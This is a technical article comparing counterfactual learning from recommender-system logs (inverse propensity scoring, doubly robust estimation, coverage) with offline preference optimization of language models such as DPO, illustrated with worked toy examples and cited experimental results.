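# Parallels between counterfactual recommender learning and offline preference optimization of language models

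## Learning from a fixed record of choices, in recommendation and in language models

A recommender system picks items, such as news stories, songs or clothes, to show to a particular user. Its operator usually keeps a log of what the system showed and how people reacted, and would like to use that log to build a better system before trying anything new on live users. Counterfactual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. It is called counterfactual because it involves estimating how users would have reacted if the system had shown them something else.

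A similar problem arises late in the training of large language models. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers tune it on responses that people or other programs have judged. In offline preference optimization, they collect the responses and judgements beforehand. A model writes the responses, raters mark which of two they prefer, and the new model learns from that record without writing any responses itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO, which trains a model on such pairs.

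Both records omit the outcomes of choices the old system did not make. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call recommender logs biased, because they over-represent whatever the old system favored, and incomplete, because they contain no feedback on the alternatives. Ordinary supervised learning has neither problem, since each input comes with its correct answer.

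### One notation for both problems

A contextual bandit is a single-step decision problem in which the decision maker sees a context, takes one action, and receives a reward for that action alone. In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) frames web search, recommendation and the tuning of large general-purpose models as contextual bandit problems.

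Write $x$ for the context, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the reward. In an online clothing shop, $x$ describes the visitor, $a$ is the garment on display, and $r$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the complete response, and $r$ is a judgement of its quality. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ in each context. The logging policy $\mu$, which some authors call the behavior policy, is the one that produced the record, and the propensity is the probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ with which it chose the recorded action. With $r(x,a)$ for the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$, the value of a policy is the average reward it would earn in use:

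$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,a)\,].$$

A complete log entry therefore has four parts: context, action, reward and propensity. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, released a real log with all four. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One picked garments uniformly at random, and the other favored garments that had drawn clicks while still trying the rest. In the campaign that covered all 80 garments, the random policy produced about 1.4 million records with a click rate of 0.35%, and the click-driven policy produced about 12.2 million with a rate of 0.50%. Because both policies ran at the same time, a researcher can estimate the value of one from the log of the other and compare the estimate with the clicks it actually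 received.

Language-model training adds one more policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a fixed model, and training penalizes the new model for moving away from it. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned to imitate good example responses. In the textbook setting, that model also generated the data, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same as the logging policy $\mu$. The two can differ in practice. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference on the preferred responses, and this substitute only approximates $\mu$.

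### Two ways to value a policy that nobody has run

Suppose an operator has $n$ records from $\mu$ and wants to know $V(\pi)$. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare the two standard approaches. The direct method fits a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log and averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{RM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

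Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) does without a reward model. It keeps the recorded rewards and multiplies each by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the propensity:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The estimate is right on average, and the reason takes one line. For a given context,

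$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a)\right] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a).$$

The propensity cancels because an action that the logging policy seldom took appears seldom in the log, but each appearance is weighted proportionally more. This requires $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ for every action that $\pi$ might take. If the logging policy could never have chosen an action, that action's term is missing from the sum, and no amount of data can restore it. Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is then easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however long the log grows.

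The direct method's error comes mainly from bias. Developers typically fit the reward model before they know which policy it will evaluate, so it may be accurate for actions the new policy never takes and inaccurate for those it does take, as Dudík and colleagues point out. For actions with no records, the model has to extrapolate. The model's error is also hard to measure from the log, according to Saito and colleagues.

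The error in IPS comes mainly from variance. The weight grows without limit as the propensity approaches zero, so a few rare actions can dominate the estimate. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Dudík and colleagues combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the reward model and corrects it with weighted residuals:

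$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{RM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

This is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct, provided that the reward model comes from separate data.

### A log with three responses

A small invented log illustrates the errors. It covers one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and rewards between 0 and 1. The logging policy generated 100 responses. C appeared once and happened to earn the full reward of 1, while the average logged rewards for A and B exactly equaled their true averages.

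| Response | Propensity | True mean reward | Times drawn | Average recorded reward | IPS value of always choosing it | Coverage number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.6 | 29 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |

The policy "always C" gives A and B probability zero, so 99 of the 100 records get a weight of zero. The remaining record has weight $1/0.01 = 100$, and the IPS estimate is $\frac{1}{100}\cdot 100 \cdot 1 = 1.0$. The simplest reward model, which averages the recorded rewards of each response, also estimates the value of "always C" as 1.0, and both methods rank the worst response first.

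IPS is still unbiased here, but that does little to help an operator who has only one log and deploys whichever policy has the highest estimate. Suppose C earns 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Over many logs of 100 draws, the IPS estimate for "always C" averages 0.4, the true value. But in any one log the estimate equals the number of times C appeared and earned 1, so it is 0 in about 67% of logs, 1 or more in the other 33%, and never 0.4. The operator would therefore choose C in about a third of such logs.

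Double robustness does not help here either, because the doubly robust estimate is $\hat r(C) + \frac{1}{100}\cdot 100\cdot(1-\hat r(C)) = 1$ whatever reward $\hat r(C)$ a separately trained model predicts. Capping the weights at 10 helps because it lowers the estimate for "always C" to 0.1 and leaves B's at 0.6, so the operator picks B. However, the capped estimate for "always C" would be low even if C were excellent.

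The last column of the table is the coverage number, which measures how well the logging policy sampled what another policy would do. It is the other policy's average importance weight:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right].$$

$\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is $1/0.29$, or about 3.4, for "always B", 100 for "always C", and exactly 1 for the logging policy itself. The average squared weight in the log, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[w^2]$, equals $\mathcal{C}^\pi$, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the IPS estimate is at most $\mathcal{C}^\pi/n$. In the example, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.63 for "always C" and no more than 0.13 for "always B".

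*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same quantity to language models, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions, to compare how much data training methods need. A cautious method can come close to a good policy with a number of records that grows only with that policy's coverage number. A method that just maximizes an estimated reward needs enough records for the worst-covered policy it could have picked. In the A/B/C log, the cautious method's data needs would depend on the coverage number of "always B", which is 3.4, and the greedy method's on that of "always C", which is 100. The paper attributes overoptimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality falls, to such poor coverage.

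*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes how the coverage number changes when the model being trained keeps supplying new responses. If the model in the example had learned to write B half the time and then produced a new log, the coverage number of "always B" would improve from 3.4 to 2, whereas with a fixed dataset it would stay at 3.4.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

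Clicks give a reward for one action at a time. Most fixed datasets for preference optimization hold comparisons: for a prompt $x$, a rater saw two responses and preferred one. To get from comparisons to rewards, researchers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

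Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,a_+) - \hat r(x,a_-)\big)\big]$$

over pairs in which the rater preferred $a_+$ to $a_-$. They then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward, less a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference policy (the average log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities). DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.

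The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy under the KL-penalized objective either. With IPS on a finite log, however, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy gets the highest estimate. A learned policy may then reflect where the logging policy happened to sample, a failure called propensity overfitting.

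Comparisons, if anything, make the problem with rare responses worse. Suppose the example's logging policy had written 50 pairs instead of 100 single responses. About one pair would contain C. If the true rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, C beats A about 48% of the time, so it is almost as likely to win as to lose. After a win, raising C's estimated reward always makes the data more probable, so no finite value fits best, whereas the plain average stopped at 1.0.

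### Three kinds of language-model data

A language model's training record can take several forms. The cases below use preference pairs, single responses with scores, and responses from a slightly older copy of the model being trained. These records differ in the ways that matter most for a comparison with recommenders.

Paid raters or a judging program supply the preferences in a fixed dataset. The logging policy that generated the responses may be an earlier model or several models, or it may be unknown. Because the dataset never changes, the new model can only move further from it during training.

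Scored responses look much more like a recommender log. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example a user who reads one response and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Richemond and colleagues argue that such feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons because it arises in ordinary use and because rating one response is easier than choosing between two strong ones. They describe the data as coming from an unknown behavior policy. If the policy were known, importance weights could correct for it, but they avoid these weights, citing high variance.

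The third kind arises from engineering. To keep hardware busy, one group of machines writes responses while another updates the model, so the model has already changed by the time it trains on a response. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses about four updates old and a 30-billion-parameter model on responses about eight updates old. Their system stores, with every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability with which the older copy chose it. This is a recorded propensity, as the recommender literature uses the term. Recalculating it later may not give the true figure, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. *Stale but Stable* (2026) likewise splits the gap between the policy that wrote the responses and the policy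 being trained into a part due to model updates and a part due to this software mismatch.

Training data that is only one model version old can be nearly harmless. *DORA* (2026) analyzed logs of 365,120 responses from training runs and found that a gap in quality between fresh responses and those one version behind disappeared after controlling for problem difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model updates. The stale responses had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for the fresh ones. The analysis measured the quality of the responses, not how well a model learns from them.

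In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they synced the copy of the model that writes responses with the copy being trained. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model solved 47.4%. Training on responses written entirely in advance raised this to 53.7%, while syncing every 100 updates gave 58.9% and syncing at every update gave 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares answers to open-ended instructions, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with responses written in advance, to 81.6% with syncing every 10 updates, and to 83.1% with syncing at every update.

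The same loss function therefore produced quite different models depending on the age of its data, and most of the difference was between data that was never refreshed and data that was refreshed occasionally. A weakness of DPO on a fixed dataset may be absent when the responses are ten updates old. Similarly, a correction that works at a lag of eight updates may fail on a public dataset that an unrelated model wrote.

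### Where the two problems match, and where they do not

| Recommender log | Language-model data | Match |
|---|---|---|
| User and page features | Prompt | Close |
| Item on display | Complete response | Inexact: a response is a long sequence of choices |
| Older recommender | Model that wrote the responses | Close if one known model wrote them all; inexact for pooled or unknown sources |
| Recorded propensity | Probability of the response under that model | Inexact: fixed datasets seldom record it, though asynchronous training can |
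| Click | Score or thumbs up | Close |
| Click | Preferred response in a pair | Inexact: a comparison informs only about the difference in reward |
| New recommender | Model after tuning | Close |

Length is probably the most awkward of these. A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a response $y$ with $m$ tokens is a product, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it out:

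$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\mu(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

Small differences compound because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the new model assigns each token of a 500-token response a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the response gets a weight of about 145, which is worse than C in the example. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is below 0.01. A recommender with 80 garments has no comparable problem. Hu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. This corrects the choice of each token but not the text before it, which was still sampled from the old model. To limit the remaining error, they discard whole responses on which the two models differ too much.

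One can partly remedy missing propensities by computing them afterwards, if the model is available. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, which adapts the reward-model, IPS and doubly robust estimators to lists of responses ranked by people. To test the estimators on real text, they took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses by popular language models. They calculated the probability of each response under two models, Phi3 and Llama 3, treated Phi3 as the logging policy, and estimated the value of mixtures of the two. Plain IPS had the largest error at every list length. With lists of only two responses, the reward model did well because the best two responses were usually about equally good, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly correct. The test also limited each policy to seven candidates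 per prompt, which makes the propensities far larger than they would be among all the texts a model could write.

### Preference tuning as causal inference

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) had already framed the tuning of language models in these terms. It starts from data in which a reader saw one text and gave it a number, such as a rating or an upvote. Such data can be biased because people choose what they read. Users who like hate speech are more likely both to come across it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings may wrongly predict that hateful text pleases readers in general. Lin and colleagues want text that *causes* a good response in a random reader, and randomly assigning texts to readers, as many crowdsourcing platforms do, provides suitable data.

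Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the readers' texts were drawn and $\pi$ the language model being trained. The objective is the average of the readers' numerical responses, each multiplied by the importance weight $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ of the text $a$ that the reader saw. This is the IPS estimator, with texts as actions and no context. It requires the same condition, here called overlap, which means that the model must not produce texts that $\mu$ could never have produced. Lin and colleagues call the method causal preference optimization (CPO) and add a doubly robust version that also uses a reward model. Although the propensities in a randomized study are known by design, Lin and colleagues used estimates from a fine-tuned language model because these worked better in their experiments.

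Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 choose between the outputs of competing methods on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On social-media comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not, the doubly robust version of CPO won significantly more often than both plain fine-tuning and a baseline that relied on a reward model alone. On short texts about the Hong Kong protests, where readers had rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong, plain CPO won against both. Its estimated reward there was 26.0, compared with 24.5 for plain fine-tuning and 22.3 for the reward-model baseline. When the researchers reversed every rating in the data used to train the reward model, the baseline got significantly worse but the doubly robust version did not.

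The reversal test is the more informative result because it shows that the propensity term has the effect that theory predicts. The win rates deserve less weight because human annotators barely agreed with one another about which text was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and GPT-4 agreed with them only slightly more. On the hate-speech data, the doubly robust method and the reward-model baseline had nearly the same estimated reward (0.245 and 0.244).

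Lin and colleagues show that the reward-model term of their doubly robust objective is mathematically equivalent to the loss that RLHF optimizes when both use the same kind of data. They observe that DPO resembles the importance-weighted term, because both raise the probability of good texts through a ratio of probabilities. They suggest that one might derive the DPO objective from that term for paired data, but leave the derivation to future work.

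## The KL penalty in direct preference optimization and the pull toward the logging policy in recommenders

DPO starts from the goal of training a language model to get a high reward while staying close to its reference policy. Several methods for learning from recommender logs similarly keep the new policy close to the one that produced the log. The methods measure distance in different ways, and the choice of measure largely determines what happens to a rare, overrated response such as C in the A/B/C log.

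### From the penalized objective to the DPO loss

The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right].$$

The order matters because the average runs over responses drawn from the first policy. For each prompt, RLHF maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

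where the positive number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference. To find the best policy, put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

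In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is maximized by $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, rescaled to sum to 1.

DPO uses this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

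$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Substituting the formula into the loss for fitting a reward model, with the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

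$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to fitting a reward model and then applying the solution to the KL-penalized objective, provided both methods can represent the same reward functions. The resulting policy has the same errors as one trained in two steps. If the preference pairs lead to a wrong reward for a response, DPO multiplies that response's reference probability by the exponential of the wrong reward.

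The loss also no longer contains an explicit penalty. It uses the reference policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset, and it doesn't measure how much probability the new model gives to other responses.

### The KL solution for the A/B/C log

Suppose that the reference policy is the logging policy, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the average recorded rewards serve as the estimates.

| Response | Reference probability | Estimated reward | $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
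|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | 148 | 103.9 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.6 | 403 | 117.0 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 220.3 | 0.499 |

The probability of C, the worst response, rises from 1% to about 50%. In this very small example of overoptimization, the policy's estimated value rises from 0.53 to 0.78 while its true value falls from 0.53 to 0.48.

The penalty fails because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. C is now 50 times as likely as before, and $\log 50$ is 3.9, so at $\beta = 0.1$ each draw of C costs 0.39. Its estimated advantage over A is 0.5. The coverage number of the new policy is about 25, far worse than the 3.4 of "always B", but its KL divergence is only 1.7. (The chi-squared divergence penalizes the coverage number itself.)

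A larger $\beta$ does not solve the problem, because a penalty strong enough to keep the probability of C low also keeps the probability of B low. The true value peaks at about 0.531 when $\beta$ is near 0.35, hardly better than the logging policy's 0.528, whereas always choosing B would give 0.6.

When the data are pairs instead of scores, $\beta$ may offer no protection. If C appears in one pair and is the preferred response, then for every $\beta$, a policy that can give each response any probability approaches the minimum of the DPO loss only as C's probability approaches 1. In practice, training stops well before that point and language models cannot set each response's probability independently, but neither limit comes from the KL penalty.

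### Distances from the log in recommender learning

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, penalize a distance between parameters. Their penalty comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the true loss of a randomized predictor. The developer fixes a prior distribution over parameters before seeing the data and then learns a new distribution. With high probability, the true loss is at most the estimated loss plus a term that grows with $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learned}\,\|\,\text{prior})$. The prior must not depend on the training data, but it may be based on the policy that generated them, so London and Sandler center it on the logging policy's parameters $\theta_0$.

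If the learned distribution is normal with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior is normal with a variance $\sigma_0^2$ at least as large, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{learned}\,\|\,\text{prior}) \le \frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Only the first term depends on $\theta$. In practice the method maximizes a capped IPS estimate minus a multiple of $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. The order is the same as in DPO, new relative to old, although the squared distance that remains is symmetric. The divergence is between distributions over parameters, so two policies can be close in this sense only if they have the same architecture.

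London and Sandler tested this on image classification, where the action is a label and the reward is 1 if the label is right. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, the logging policy earned an average reward of 0.377. Ordinary regularization, which pulls parameters toward zero, gave 0.348, and the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims gave 0.334. Pulling toward the logging policy gave 0.555, and a variant that uses the logarithm of the new policy's probabilities gave 0.614. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten clothing categories, the variance penalty gave 0.806 and the two new methods gave 0.796 and 0.798, a statistically insignificant difference.

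The large gain on CIFAR-100 is probably due in large part to the quality of the logging policy, which had been trained on 1,000 correctly labeled images. Every new policy started with all parameters at zero, so the penalty provided information from that training that the competing methods lacked. When the logging policy was worse than random choice, the penalty did more harm than ordinary regularization.

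Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, compare the action probabilities themselves, but in the opposite order from DPO. Their penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\right] \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log w_i .$$

Since $\mu$ is fixed, minimizing this is the same as minimizing $-\frac1n\sum_i\log\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$, the usual supervised loss for predicting the logged actions. This loss does not require recorded propensities.

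The justification for this penalty is the variance of IPS. Importance weights average 1 under the logging policy, and when they all stay close to 1, the average of $-\log w$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, is about half their variance. The approximation fails when weights are large. For the policy in the table above, half the variance of the weights is about 12, but $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is only 0.75. C's term in the divergence is slightly negative, because the divergence penalizes taking probability away from A and B but doesn't penalize giving it to C. Replacing the KL term in the objective $J$ with this one, with the coefficient still at 0.1, would raise C's probability from 0.50 to 0.79.

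Ma and colleagues avoid this outcome because they also change the reward term. Using the inequality $\log w \le w - 1$, they replace each importance weight with its logarithm, which gives a lower bound on the estimated improvement if rewards are never negative. A simple form of their objective maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (r_i + \epsilon)\,\log\pi(a_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of imitation. In the A/B/C log, each response then gets a probability proportional to its total reward plus $\epsilon$ times its number of appearances. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.66 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.017 for C, and the true value is 0.530. That is safe but timid. The logarithm does most of the work, since C would get just 0.019 with no imitation term at all.

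In an advertising log of 21 million records from Criteo, Ma and colleagues found one record with a weight of about 49,000 for a policy that picks ads uniformly at random. They trained a policy with both terms and then always took its most likely action, which improved on pure imitation by an estimated 0.6 to 2.9 clicks per 10,000 impressions. For plain IPS with weights capped at 100, the interval was −0.6 to 1.9. However, always taking the most likely action of the pure imitation policy, which ignores rewards, gained 0.2 to 2.4, so much of the benefit may have come from removing randomness from a decent logging policy.

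A third approach measures the divergence between distributions over log records. In Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, the concern is that the log may be an unrepresentative sample. The method considers every reweighting $Q$ of the records with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{log})$ below some limit, and it values a policy by its worst estimate among them. The worst reweighting gives record $i$ a weight proportional to

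$$e^{-w_i r_i/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls the degree of caution. (Faury and colleagues also cap the weights $w_i$, which the example below omits.)

This is the KL solution with the sign reversed. The exponential in DPO raises the probability of responses with high estimated rewards, but here it lowers the influence of records with high weighted rewards, most of all C's record, which has a weighted reward of 100. With $\gamma = 10$, the estimate for "always C" falls from 1.0 to almost zero. If every B record earned 0.6, the estimate for "always B" falls only from 0.6 to 0.52, so the method picks B. The method has no explicit pull toward the logging policy, but the estimates for policies near that one fall only a little because their weights are moderate.

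The version of this method that adjusts $\gamma$ during training beat the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims on three of four classification datasets converted into logs. In the clearest case, it got 0.783 labels wrong per example, compared with 0.918 for the variance penalty. On the two datasets where Faury and colleagues varied the size of the log, the advantage disappeared with large logs, as their theory predicts.

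| Method | What the distance compares | Order | Origin of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Probabilities of responses | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\Vert\,\text{reference})$ | The penalized objective of RLHF |
| London and Sandler | Parameters | Symmetric, derived from $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learned}\,\Vert\,\text{prior})$ | A bound on the true loss |
| Ma and colleagues | Probabilities of actions | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{logging}\,\Vert\,\text{new})$ | An approximation to the variance of IPS |
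| Faury and colleagues | Weights of log records | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{worst case}\,\Vert\,\text{log})$ | Protection against an unrepresentative log |

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

In 2024 three research groups proposed adding a supervised term to DPO as a remedy for overoptimization. The combined method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(a \mid x)],$$

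where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. Apart from a constant, the addition is $\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If the reference policy produced the data, this is exactly the imitation penalty of Ma and colleagues. (A shift in the reward baseline can introduce a supervised term of this kind without anyone intending it.)

The justification for language models is different, however. Huang and colleagues retrace the argument, which starts from an explicitly pessimistic problem:

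$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\hat r}\;\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}(\hat r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\hat r)$ is the loss of the reward function $\hat r$ on the preference data. For each policy, the inner minimum selects the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with the reference, subject to a penalty $\mathcal{L}$ for fitting the data badly. If the dataset covers a response well, its reward cannot change much without raising the loss. The reward of a response like C can drop a long way with little increase in the loss, so a policy that gives C high probability scores poorly.

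Searching over all reward functions for every candidate policy is impractical for a language model. The next step is therefore to swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the KL solution, which we can call $\pi_{\hat r}$, and the bracket after $\alpha$ becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r}).$$

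The loss $\mathcal{L}(\hat r)$ becomes the DPO loss of $\pi_{\hat r}$. What remains is DPO plus the supervised term.

Swapping the two operations preserves the value of the problem if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed architecture generally do not meet this condition, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of a third network of the same size. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

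The counterexample has $n$ comparisons and two prompts. The important prompt is the second, which has four responses. A safe response has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A common response has the remaining probability and reward 0. Only two reward functions are available, and they differ only in which rare response gets reward 1. In at least 6% of datasets, neither rare response appears in any pair, so both reward functions fit equally well. The supervised term cannot separate them either, because the two rare responses have the same reference probability, so the method may pick the wrong function.

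With 100 comparisons and $\beta$ of about 0.11, the wrong choice gives roughly half the probability on that prompt to a worthless response that never appears in the data. The policy "always choose the safe response" has a coverage number of only 2, so a properly pessimistic method should be able to match it. Smaller values of $\beta$ leave a gap that does not shrink as data accumulate. For larger values, the first prompt in the construction keeps the gap from shrinking faster than $1/\log n$.

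A convex set would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives each rare response a reward of 1/2. This average fits the data equally well and has a smaller $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})$, so the method would select it and the rare responses would stay rare.

The counterexample is artificial, with only two reward functions and an unlucky tie-break. It shows that a supervised term does not guarantee pessimism for the models people actually train, but the derivation still gives a fair reason to expect that the term often helps in practice.

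### When another model wrote the responses

When the reference policy and the logging policy differ, the KL penalty keeps the new model near a policy that did not generate the data. The importance weight splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

The penalty restrains only the first factor. The accuracy of the estimated rewards depends on the whole product.

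Suppose the A/B/C log stays the same but the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, C's probability rises to 0.97 and the true value falls to 0.40. The KL divergence from the reference is 1.1, lower than the 1.7 in the matched case, even though the new policy depends almost entirely on one record. A small KL divergence from the reference is therefore not evidence that a model has stayed close to its data.

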